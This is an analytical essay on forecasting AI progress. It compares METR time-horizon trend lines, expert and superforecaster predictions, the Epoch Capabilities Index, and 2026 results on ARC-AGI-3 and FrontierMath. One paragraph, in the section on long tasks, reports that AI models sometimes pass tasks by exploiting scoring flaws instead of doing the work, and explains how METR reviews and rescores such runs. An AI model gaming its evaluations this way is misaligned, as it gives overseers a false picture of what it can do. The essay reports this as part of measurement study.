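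The horizon measures task difficulty, not how long the AI model works. AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. A model also doesn't have an even chance of succeeding at every task at its horizon. GPT-5 has a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, but on tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

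The method works only if the time a task takes humans is a good guide to how hard it is for AI models. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) reports that human time strongly predicts the models' success. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed results for 228 tasks and 26 AI models without assuming that each doubling of human time makes a task harder by the same amount. Among tasks that take humans between 2 and 30 minutes, the longer ones were barely harder for the models. Raising the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore a much smaller achievement than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

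### One series, several doubling times

When Ziegler, Barnes and Chan (2025) and other researchers at METR introduced the measure, they found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and noted that growth might have sped up in 2024. In January 2026 METR (2026) moved to version 1.1 of the test, which has 31 tasks of eight hours or more instead of 14, and estimated the horizons of 14 models again. The doubling time depends heavily on which models go into the fit:

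| Models in the fit | Doubling time |
|---|---|
| 2019 to 2025, original estimate | 207 days |
| Since 2019, version 1.1 | 196 days |
| Since 2023, version 1.1 | 131 days |
| Since 2024, version 1.1 | 89 days |

Estimates of the doubling time depend on the test version and the models included, as well as the start date. In August 2025, *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, 2025) put the doubling time at 185 days for 2024 and 135 days for 2025 up to then. METR's later figure for the whole period since 2024 is shorter than either, because it comes from a new version of the test and includes models released after August. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* gives roughly three and a half months for 2025, or about 107 days.

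Other estimates of the doubling time in 2026 were close to four months. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that Daniel Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Eli Lifland shortened his to 4.5. Both cited the faster trend in version 1.1 and new models that had kept up the pace seen since 2024.

Fithian's result is a reason to distrust the faster fits. In *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, Lee (2026) reports horizons of 4 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023 and 40 minutes for o1 in December 2024. The best models crossed most of the easy stretch in those 21 months, which could make growth since 2023 look faster than it was. But the pace did not drop afterwards. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, is 12 hours, which implies a doubling about every 3.4 months over the 14 months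 after o1.

### What the panel expected

The Forecasting Research Institute, which had run the 2022 tournament, surveyed its panel between 20 April and 11 May 2026. One question asked for the longest 80% horizon that any AI model would reach by the end of the year. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives the record at the start of the survey as 1.5 hours. From 20 April to 31 December is 255 days, so a trend line predicts

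1.5 × 2^(255 / doubling time in days)

hours. METR fits its doubling times to 50% horizons, but it finds very similar trends at 80%. For the three groups of people, the table shows the doubling time that would produce their median forecast.

| Forecast | Doubling time (days) | 80% horizon on 31 December 2026 (hours) |
|---|---|---|
| No change | none | 1.5 |
| Public, median | 255 | 3.0 |
| Experts, median | 216 | 3.4 |
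| Superforecasters, median | 209 | 3.5 |
| Trend from 2019 to 2025 | 207 | 3.5 |
| Trend since 2023 | 131 | 5.8 |
| Four-month doubling | 122 | 6.4 |
| Trend since 2024 | 89 | 10.9 |

The median forecasts of the experts and superforecasters almost exactly matched the slowest trend line. The medians alone don't show whether the forecasters extended the long-run trend or started from a faster one and expected progress to slow.

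The trend lines are also inconclusive. They all come from the same series, but the fastest gives a horizon three times as long as the slowest. A forecaster who uses the full series has more data, but most of it comes from models trained before reinforcement learning became so important. One who starts in 2024 captures current methods, but has few models to work with and may mistake a temporary burst for a lasting change. Forecasters have to use judgement to choose between these windows, even though extrapolation is supposed to replace that kind of judgement.

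The panel's answers about when an AI model would reach an 80% horizon of eight hours suggest that many members did expect a slowdown. The trend lines in the table reach that level between November 2026 and September 2027. The median forecast was 2028 among superforecasters, 2030 among experts and 2037 among the public. If the growth rate implied by the experts' own forecast for 2026 continued, the horizon would also reach eight hours by September 2027.

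### The result after 18 days

On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart. The model's 80% time horizon was 3 hours 6 minutes, double the record at the start of the survey and 18 minutes below the experts' median forecast for the end of December.

One release can't establish a new growth rate, but it changes the forecasts from the same trend lines. Starting from 3.1 hours on 8 May, the slowest line reaches 6.9 hours by the end of the year and the fastest reaches 19.6. Anyone who forecast from the long-run trend in April would have had to double their forecast within three weeks without changing the method.

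It also makes the possible errors lopsided. A record can't fall unless METR revises it, so the experts' median can be at most 0.3 hours too high, but it can be too low by any amount. The fastest trend line's forecast of 10.9 hours can still be too high or too low.

One weakness of the comparison is that its trend lines start on the day the survey opened, when the published record was 1.5 hours, whereas METR fits its trends to the dates on which developers release models. If the record-holding model had come out 60 days earlier, a trend line starting from its release would have 315 days to grow and would predict 4.3 hours at the slowest rate instead of 3.5. On the other hand, METR needs at least a week or two to test a model, so a model released in late December may not count. This testing delay cancels the delay between the first model's release and the survey if the two are equally long.

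The panel also forecast too low a score on LiveCodeBench Pro Hard, a set of difficult competitive programming problems. It predicted 14%, and the actual score was 33%. The two figures refer to different sets of problems, so some of the 19-point gap may come from differences between the problems rather than from faster progress.

Ajeya Cotra's 2026 forecast depended on both her choice of trend and her own adjustment to it. On 14 January, when the record was about five hours, she predicted the best 50% horizon at the end of the year. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) explains that the trend from 2019 to 2025 implied somewhat less than 20 hours. She raised this to 24 because growth might recently have sped up, and gave a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th of 40. The trend since 2023 would have given about 32 hours, and the trend since 2024 about 77.

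In March, after Opus 4.6's result, Cotra wrote that her forecasts for software engineering already felt much too conservative. She had adjusted the trend in the direction the evidence then supported, but she had started from the slowest version of it. Her forecast still had almost ten months to run, so it had not yet been proven wrong.

### Forecasting a slowdown

According to Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, a team from the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School compared several curves fitted to METR's data in early 2026 and predicted that growth would level off. This forecast was more cautious than any of METR's trend lines. The next model released scored well above the predicted path.

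No exponential trend can continue forever, so the team's general premise was reasonable. But it is hard to tell from the early part of an S-curve where it will level off. METR does not fit an S-curve because its data show no slowdown so far, and without a slowdown, tiny differences in early data can produce very different ceilings.

Suppose, for example, that the horizon is five hours today and that it doubled every four months early on. If it will eventually level off at 20 hours, it should have been 48 minutes a year ago. If it will level off at 200 hours, it should have been 38 minutes. Measurement error could easily hide that difference, but two years from now the horizon would be 19 hours on the first curve and 124 hours on the second.

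The critic estimates how long a trend will last using Lindy's law, the rule of thumb that a process nobody understands will continue for about as long as it has lasted so far. If AI progress has followed one trend for seven years, the chance that it continues for at least t more years is 7/(7 + t). This gives a 22% chance of a break within two years, and about 9% within the 255 days of the panel's forecast.

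But the rule counts from the last change in the trend, so the forecaster has to decide when that was, which is another form of choosing the window. If the trend changed at the start of 2024, it was only 2.3 years old in April 2026, and the chance of a break before the end of December rises to 23%. The rule also doesn't predict whether a break would bring slower or faster growth, and a forecaster who knows something about chip supply or training methods shouldn't forecast as if they knew nothing about the process.

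### Running out of long tasks

The measurements have become less reliable as AI models have improved. To estimate a model's horizon, METR needs tasks that the model fails as well as tasks it completes. Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest ones, so METR had few tasks left for finding the limit of the model's ability. The 95% interval for its 50% horizon runs from 5.3 to 66 hours. Horizons would take almost eleven months to grow from the low end of that interval to the high end on the trend since 2024, and about two years on the trend since 2019.

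Joel Becker of METR told Lee that adding or removing a single task could have changed the estimate for Opus 4.6 from 14.5 hours to something like 8 or 20. In February, METR (2026) described even the enlarged task suite in version 1.1 as nearly saturated. When it added Mythos Preview in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

This affects the panel's question about 2026 less because 80% horizons are much shorter than 50% horizons. The eight-hour question is harder to resolve. If the 80% horizon is a fifth of the 50% horizon, a model with an 80% horizon of eight hours would have a 50% horizon of 40 hours, while the longest tasks Lee describes take roughly 30 hours. A forecaster who answered 2030 may have been too pessimistic about AI progress, or may have doubted that METR could measure such a model before then.

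Longer tasks cost a lot to build. METR pays people at least $50 an hour, so timing one person on a 160-hour task costs at least $8,000, and few experienced programmers can leave their jobs for weeks to do it. METR (2026) also says that nobody has clearly defined the population of tasks from which the test draws. Two reasonable sets of months-long tasks could therefore produce quite different trends, so anyone forecasting several years ahead is partly predicting which tasks METR will choose.

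Scores also depend on how testers count cheating. An AI model sometimes passes a task by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the work. METR searches the results for such runs, has several people review the suspicious ones, and changes scores where necessary. Suppose a model passes five of its six attempts at a task, but two of those passes involve cheating. Its success rate is 83% if every pass counts, 50% if cheating counts as failure, and 75% if the testers discard those two runs. Only the first is above the 80% line. If a model cheats often on long tasks, the counting rule can therefore change its horizon considerably.

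### METR's reports of November 2026

METR has since extended the test. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, present its evaluations of public AI models on work related to AI research. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, and found that some capabilities are still growing exponentially. This finding counts against the forecast of a slowdown.

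The results were weaker on work that requires judgement. When METR asked AI models to design new evaluations, its staff considered none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 reached what METR calls "borderline above the bar" on evaluation design, whereas models a year earlier had been clearly below it.

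On 5 November, METR published a separate report on progress inside Anthropic. Its main estimate, according to the Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, is that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (one number per AI model, estimated from many benchmarks) have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR attributes most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research, and is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause it.

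The acceleration would have surprised forecasters of both kinds. Extending the trend from before October 2025 would have predicted no acceleration. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger thezvi writes that Ryan Greenblatt had expected research to speed up by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. In a later post, thezvi reports that Kokotajlo, whose *AI 2027* scenario had been too fast for 2025, had put the probability of the acceleration that occurred at about 4%.

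The evidence for the acceleration has gaps. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's caution that the index measures easily checked tasks and that the earlier pace may have been unusually slow. Anthropic also removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful, so readers must rely on METR's judgement. Part of the acceleration appears only in unreleased models, which are not on METR's public chart of time horizons.

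### Horizons on real work

Ramez Naam, in *The Real World vs the Graphs*, argues that METR's horizons and the forecasts built on them greatly overstate what AI can do in practice. He estimates an 80% horizon of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, using data from inside AI companies on the work employees give to AI agents. He raised OpenAI's figure to allow for ambiguous or impossible tasks and faulty tools.

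He compares these with the horizons that the companies' models should have on METR's scale, judging by their scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Those are about 6 hours for Google, which is 41 times as long, and about 9 hours for OpenAI, which is 33 times as long. He thinks the gap is also widening, because OpenAI's 80% horizon on real work grew much more slowly from June to October than METR's trend predicts.

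METR had already said that its horizons don't carry over directly to ordinary jobs. The people it times are new to the task, and Naam cites an estimate that someone who knows the project may be up to ten times as fast. A job that takes an OpenAI researcher 16 minutes could therefore count as 2 hours 40 minutes on METR's scale, close to the 3 hours 6 minutes measured for Mythos Preview. Much of the rest of the 33-fold gap depends on extrapolating from index scores to horizons longer than the one METR measured for Mythos Preview.

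The claim about slow growth depends on the success rate. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports that between March and October 2026 its agents' estimated success rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks that take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Fitting METR's kind of curve through the two groups, with each placed at the geometric middle of its range, gives these rough horizons:

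| Horizon on OpenAI's research tasks | March | October | Implied doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% success | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes | 5 months |
| 80% success | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

By this estimate, the 80% horizon hardly moved, as Naam says, while the 50% horizon grew almost as fast as on METR's test. The 80% figures are less certain because they extend a curve fitted to tasks of several hours down to tasks of a few minutes. If they are right, OpenAI's agents became much better at long tasks but not much more reliable on short ones, whereas METR found that the two horizons rise together.

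The average success rate also depends on the mix of work. OpenAI's agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models. If researchers hand over harder kinds of work as the agents improve, the average success rate will rise more slowly than the agents' ability. METR avoids this problem by giving every AI model the same tasks, but those tasks leave out the messier work that Naam cares about.

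Naam's criticism is therefore mostly about what a time horizon means, and would apply even to a perfect forecast of METR's chart. His figures suggest that the panel forecast the chart less accurately than the trend lines did. He puts the 80% horizon of Mythos Preview at 4 hours, not 3 hours 6 minutes, which would already exceed all three medians. His estimates of 6 and 9 hours for Google's and OpenAI's later models are closer to the trend lines since 2023 and 2024 than to the experts' forecast of 3.4 hours.

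## A combined capability index, and new benchmarks without a history

Naam estimated the time horizons of Google's and OpenAI's later models from their scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks into one number per model. Like METR's time horizon, the index has no upper limit, so a forecaster can extend its trend for years and then convert the result into a score on a particular benchmark. The conversion needs a curve fitted to earlier scores, and a new benchmark on which every model scores close to zero provides almost no data for fitting one.

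### How the index is estimated

Ho and colleagues used the S-curve from the second section, in which a score depends on the model's ability and the benchmark's difficulty and slope. They had to estimate all three at once from a table of scores with many gaps, because few models have been tested on the same benchmarks.

For example, suppose model P scores 73% on an easy test and 27% on a hard one, and both tests have a slope of 1. The log-odds of these scores are +1 and −1, so the hard test is two units more difficult than the easy one. Model Q has taken only the hard test and scored 50%, so its ability equals that test's difficulty. That is one unit above P's ability, so Q should score about 88% on the easy test.

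The real table had 1,324 scores, for 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Ho and colleagues left out models with three or fewer scores. They then chose the abilities, difficulties and slopes that minimized the squared differences between predicted and actual scores, with a small penalty on extreme values. The predictions stay the same if every ability and difficulty shifts by the same amount, or if the whole scale is stretched and the slopes are flattened to match, so they fixed one benchmark, WinoGrande, at a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. That left 253 numbers to estimate, with about five scores for each.

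The public index uses a different scale, on which Claude 3.5 Sonnet has 130 points and GPT-5 has 150. Their scores in the original units were 1.81 and 2.65, so one original unit is about 24 points. Ho and colleagues found progress of 0.55 units a year, or about 13 points. The fit uses neither release dates nor compute, so the method does not assume the steady rise over time.

### From a projected index to a score

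Epoch AI fitted a trend to index data from 1 September 2026. It puts the best model at 169.9 on 31 December, with a 90% prediction interval from 166.2 to 176.3. Take an invented benchmark on which a model with an index of 150 scores 20% and a model with 160 scores 50%. Its difficulty is 160. The log-odds rise by 1.386 between the two models, so the slope is 0.139 per index point. The forecast for the end of the year is

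σ(0.139 × (169.9 − 160)) = σ(1.37), or about 80%

and the interval for the index becomes a range of 70% to 91% for the score.

That range is too narrow because it treats the benchmark's curve as exact. When Ho and colleagues hid a tenth of the scores at a time and predicted them from the rest, the typical error was about ten percentage points. This was easier than forecasting because the fit could use the same model's other scores and the scores of later models. A straight line with flat ends at 0% and 100% did about as well as the S-curve, so even 1,324 scores aren't enough to tell which shape is right.

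The conversion also assumes that one number describes a model well enough. For benchmarks that suit some developers' models better than others', Ho and colleagues think extrapolating the benchmark's own scores may be better.

### Forecasting the index itself

Ho and colleagues tested their trend by fitting a line to the record-setting models released before September 2024 and extending it for a year. The line was slightly too low, and the shortfall grew when they included the sparser data from before 2023. They had deliberately chosen a cutoff close to the worst possible date, since the first reasoning models came out in September 2024.

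They also built a detector for changes in the trend, which raises an alarm if the pace of progress at least doubles. In simulations it usually detected a doubling within two or three months, but it also raised an alarm in 38% of simulations with no change. On the real data it found a break in April 2024, after which progress was 1.95 times as fast, just too small an increase to raise an alarm.

Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* looked for the same break by fitting a line that could bend once to 17 record-setting models from December 2021 to December 2025. The best-fitting line bends on 8 April 2024, when the pace rises from 8.3 to 15.5 points a year. That is an increase of 87%, which Epoch AI describes as about 90%. The 90% interval for the speed-up runs from 1.3x to 3.1x, so the evidence that progress sped up is fairly good, but the size of the speed-up is uncertain.

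The two paces can serve as forecasts:

| Target date | Starting record | Pace (points a year) | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | 127.6 (April 2024) | 8 | 138 | 150 |
| Early September 2026 | 155.1 (December 2025) | 15 | 166 | 167 |

These forecasts are simple arithmetic on record scores, which can differ by about a point between editions of the index. The choice of edition hardly affects the second forecast. It is still about 166 if it starts from 154.7, the fitted trend's value in early December 2025, or from 154.0, the older edition's record, which Gemini 3 Pro had set in November. The 167 is Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began to release on 3 September.

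The first forecast missed by 12 points, or about ten months of progress at the later pace, but it was still 47% closer than a forecast of no change. The second missed by about one point and was roughly 90% closer than a forecast of no change. Extrapolation worked well only when the pace held, and a forecaster in April 2024 could not have seen the change in pace from the index.

A forecaster at that time might well have made a less accurate forecast than 138. Between GPT-4 in March 2023 and GPT-4 Turbo in April 2024, the record rose by only 1.4 points. Extending that pace gives 129 for August 2025. The forecast of 138 assumes a pace of 8 points a year. That pace comes from a longer series that includes the jump to GPT-4, and from a fit made with knowledge of where the trend would bend. The forecast is also a backtest, since Epoch AI introduced the index only in October 2025, so there are no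 human forecasts of the index from 2024 to compare it with.

### Did reasoning models cause the break?

Epoch AI suggests that the arrival of reasoning models and greater use of reinforcement learning caused the break. The dates seem to count against this. The best estimate for the break is April 2024, and even the end of its 90% interval, 19 August, comes before OpenAI released o1-preview and o1-mini on 12 September.

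The method can explain the discrepancy, because it fits a line that can change slope but can't jump. If progress both jumped and sped up in September 2024, the best-fitting bend will come earlier. Epoch AI later fitted separate lines to non-reasoning models, which gained 6 points a year, and reasoning models, which gained 14. On 12 September 2024 the reasoning line was already almost 5 points above the other. Extended backwards, the two lines cross in early February 2024, several months before anyone could use a reasoning model.

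The line for non-reasoning models reaches about 138 in August 2025, the same as the forecast from the earlier pace. The 12 points missing from that forecast are therefore the gap between this line and the one for reasoning models. About 5 of those points come from the initial jump and 7 from faster growth afterwards.

*Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (Epoch AI, 2026) also found that separate lines predicted best, with the smallest errors on the index, on METR's time horizon and on a combined mathematics index. It compared eight curves, from a single straight line to a hyperbola that becomes infinite at a finite date. Each curve was fitted to the data up to some date and its error measured over the following six months, then the test was repeated with one more observation. Several other accelerating curves had errors almost as small, so the test does not determine how fast progress will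 be from here.

It also relies partly on hindsight, because nobody choosing curves in the summer of 2024 would have thought to give reasoning models their own line. Epoch AI adds that within a few months, developers used more reinforcement learning, their models began to write out long chains of reasoning, and the models used more computation at run time. The trend can't show how much each change contributed.

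The fourth measure, WeirdML, is a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, and it showed no acceleration. This gives some support to the idea that reinforcement learning is part of the reason the other three sped up, because WeirdML tests models under conditions that recent training has not focused on. Models get only five attempts to submit working code and can't use outside tools. But WeirdML has only about a year of scores from before reasoning models, so a moderate acceleration could have gone undetected. The other three measures mostly cover mathematics and programming, where reinforcement learning is easier to apply because a computer can check the answers. Progress may not be as fast on work that is harder to check.

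Developers might also have made the index rise faster by tuning their models to well-known benchmarks. Ho and colleagues checked for this by estimating abilities twice, once from recent benchmarks that major laboratories report results on and once from recent benchmarks they ignore. Estimated abilities were 0.12 units higher on the first group, or about three index points. Random divisions of the benchmarks often produced gaps that large, so this is weak evidence of tuning. Even if tuning caused the gap, three points would not explain the break.

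Whether there was a second break is less clear. METR's estimate of a 1.9-fold speed-up since October 2025 used Anthropic's version of the index. On the public version, the record rose by about 13 points a year from September 2024 to October 2025 and by about 18 points a year from then until Astra. That is a 1.4-fold speed-up, but the record in October 2025 was two points below the fitted trend, an unusually low starting point.

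### What people expected of the index in 2026

The AI Digest survey of forecasts for 2026, which closed on 25 January according to AI Futures Project, included a question about the index, but AI Digest does not appear to have published the median answer. The best substitute is a market that copied the question on Manifold, a prediction site that uses play money. In April 2026, that market, *What will be the highest Epoch Capabilities Index score in 2026?*, gave a 28% chance to a record between 170 and 175, 26% to one between 175 and 180, and 19% to anything higher. If probability is spread evenly within each band, the median was about 174. The same calculation for March gives 172.

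| Forecast for 31 December 2026 | Index |
|---|---|
| No change from December 2025 | 155.1 |
| 8 points a year from December 2025 | 163.5 |
| Epoch AI's trend, data to 1 September 2026 | 169.9 |
| 15 points a year from December 2025 | 170.9 |
| Manifold median, March 2026 | about 172 |
| Manifold median, April 2026 | about 174 |

The crowd expected slightly faster progress than the trend, unlike the crowds of 2021 and 2022. It also had newer information than was used for the 15-point line in the table, since GPT-5.4 Pro had raised the record to 158.6 in early March. But a line drawn from that score at the same pace also reaches 171, so the newer record doesn't explain the difference.

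Astra's 167 was within Epoch AI's 90% interval for early September, which ran from 162.0 to 170.8. To reach the April median of 174, the record would have to climb seven points in the remaining four months, a pace of more than 21 points a year. Reaching 171 by the end of the year would take a pace of about 12. The trend therefore looks more likely to be closer, but a single strong release in December could make the April median closer instead. The resolution rule adds some uncertainty, because the market uses the scores Epoch AI shows at the end of the year, and whoever settles it may adjust them if their meaning changes.

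### ARC-AGI-3 and scores near zero

ARC-AGI-3 places an AI system in unfamiliar, game-like environments and leaves it to work out the rules. People can solve all of them. When ARC Prize, the foundation behind the benchmark, released it in March 2026, the best AI systems scored almost nothing. Gemini 3.1 Pro led with 0.37% in the first version of the benchmark's paper, and Claude Opus 4.6 led with 0.50% in the April revision. ARC Prize then measured 30.2% for Claude Opus 5 in July and 62.7% for GPT-6 Astra on 3 September.

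No curve fitted in March could have given a useful forecast, because tiny differences between scores near zero determine the fitted slope, as in the invented example from the second section. A rise from 0.37% to 0.50% increases the log-odds by 0.30, as much as a rise from 50% to more than 57%.

The index can't make up for this without knowing the benchmark's slope. Opus 4.6 has an index of 155.0, and Astra is 12 points above it. If the curve has to pass through Opus 4.6's 0.50%, the forecast for Astra depends almost entirely on a number that the forecaster has to guess:

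| Assumed slope per index point | Forecast for a model with an index of 167 |
|---|---|
| 0.14 | 3% |
| 0.3 | 16% |
| 0.5 | 67% |
| 0.7 | 96% |

The index fits raw scores instead of log-odds, which avoids the exaggerated differences but leaves the difficulty of a new benchmark almost undetermined. If a model scores 0.50% and the curve predicts 0.01%, the error is only half a percentage point, which barely affects the fit. But with a slope of 0.5, a score of 0.01% implies a benchmark eight index points harder than a score of 0.50% does, a difference of more than six months of progress. This helps explain why Ho and colleagues think they overestimated the difficulty of the newest benchmarks. Forecasts based on such estimates would tend to be too low.

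Claude Opus 5's 30.2% made a fit possible, but the prediction still depended on the variable used for the horizontal axis. An S-curve through the March and July scores, plotted by date, predicts 66% for 3 September. With the two Claude models' release dates instead, it predicts 56%. The actual score of 62.7% is between these predictions, while a forecast of no change would have missed by more than 32 points. An S-curve through the same two scores, plotted against the capability index, predicts 94% for a model with an index of 167. Opus 5 may be better at ARC-AGI-3 than its index suggests, which would make the curve too steep. All three calculations use hindsight, and the forecast period is only six weeks.

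### Two scores on one day

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives the model's score on ARC-AGI-3 as 99.9%. ARC Prize measured both this score and the 62.7% on the same day. The scores differ because ARC Prize used two harnesses, the software that passes each environment to the model and returns its moves. The 62.7% came from its standard harness, which treats every developer's model alike and is used for comparisons. The 99.9% came from a second harness with features OpenAI designed to manage what the model keeps in view as it plays.

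Changing the harness therefore added 37 points, more than the record had risen in the previous six weeks. A forecast of 81% would have missed both results by more than 18 points. Elicitation (assumption 5) can explain the gap, but the rules of the test (assumption 6) determine which score counts, so a forecaster has to know them in advance. Treating the March score and the 99.9% as one trend would also exaggerate progress, because part of the rise would come from the new harness.

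### FrontierMath Tier 4

Tier 4 is the hardest part of FrontierMath. When Epoch AI launched it in July 2025 with 50 problems, the best score was about 5%. By 21 December 2025 it had risen to 18.8%, according to Manifold. In September 2026, Astra scored 97.6%.

A forecaster in December had two scores, both low but clearly above zero. If the launch score dates from mid-July, a straight line through the two scores reaches 41% in early September 2026 and an S-curve reaches 72%. Both forecasts were too low, but the S-curve missed by 26 points, while a forecast of no change would have missed by 79.

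The 72% forecast is less certain than it looks, because the starting score of 5% on 50 problems amounts to only two or three problems solved. The S-curve forecast would be 79% if the best model had solved two problems at launch, and 65% if it had solved three. The lower starting score gives a higher forecast because it makes the later rise look faster.

Epoch AI also changed the test. In June 2026 it published a corrected version of FrontierMath after finding errors in 42% of all its problems, and Tier 4 shrank from 50 problems to 43. If all seven missing problems were unsolvable as written and the other 43 were sound, no system could have scored above 86% on the original set. The errors that Epoch AI fixed could also have lowered earlier scores by causing correct answers to be marked wrong. Some of the rise from 18.8% to 97.6% may therefore come from the corrections, which a forecaster in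 December 2025 would have had to anticipate along with the improvement in AI systems' mathematical ability.

Manifold's users could also bet on whether the Tier 4 record would pass certain thresholds during 2026. Their probabilities from December 2025 would be the right comparison for the S-curve's 72%. For ARC-AGI-3, a fair comparison would need a human forecast registered before July, when the first substantial score appeared. Results on other benchmarks are a poor substitute. The survey median that came so close on FrontierMath in 2025 was for its easier tiers, and the Forecasting Research Institute's panel forecast LiveCodeBench Pro Hard on a different set of problems from the one used for the result. It is still unknown whether people would have beaten the curves on either new benchmark.
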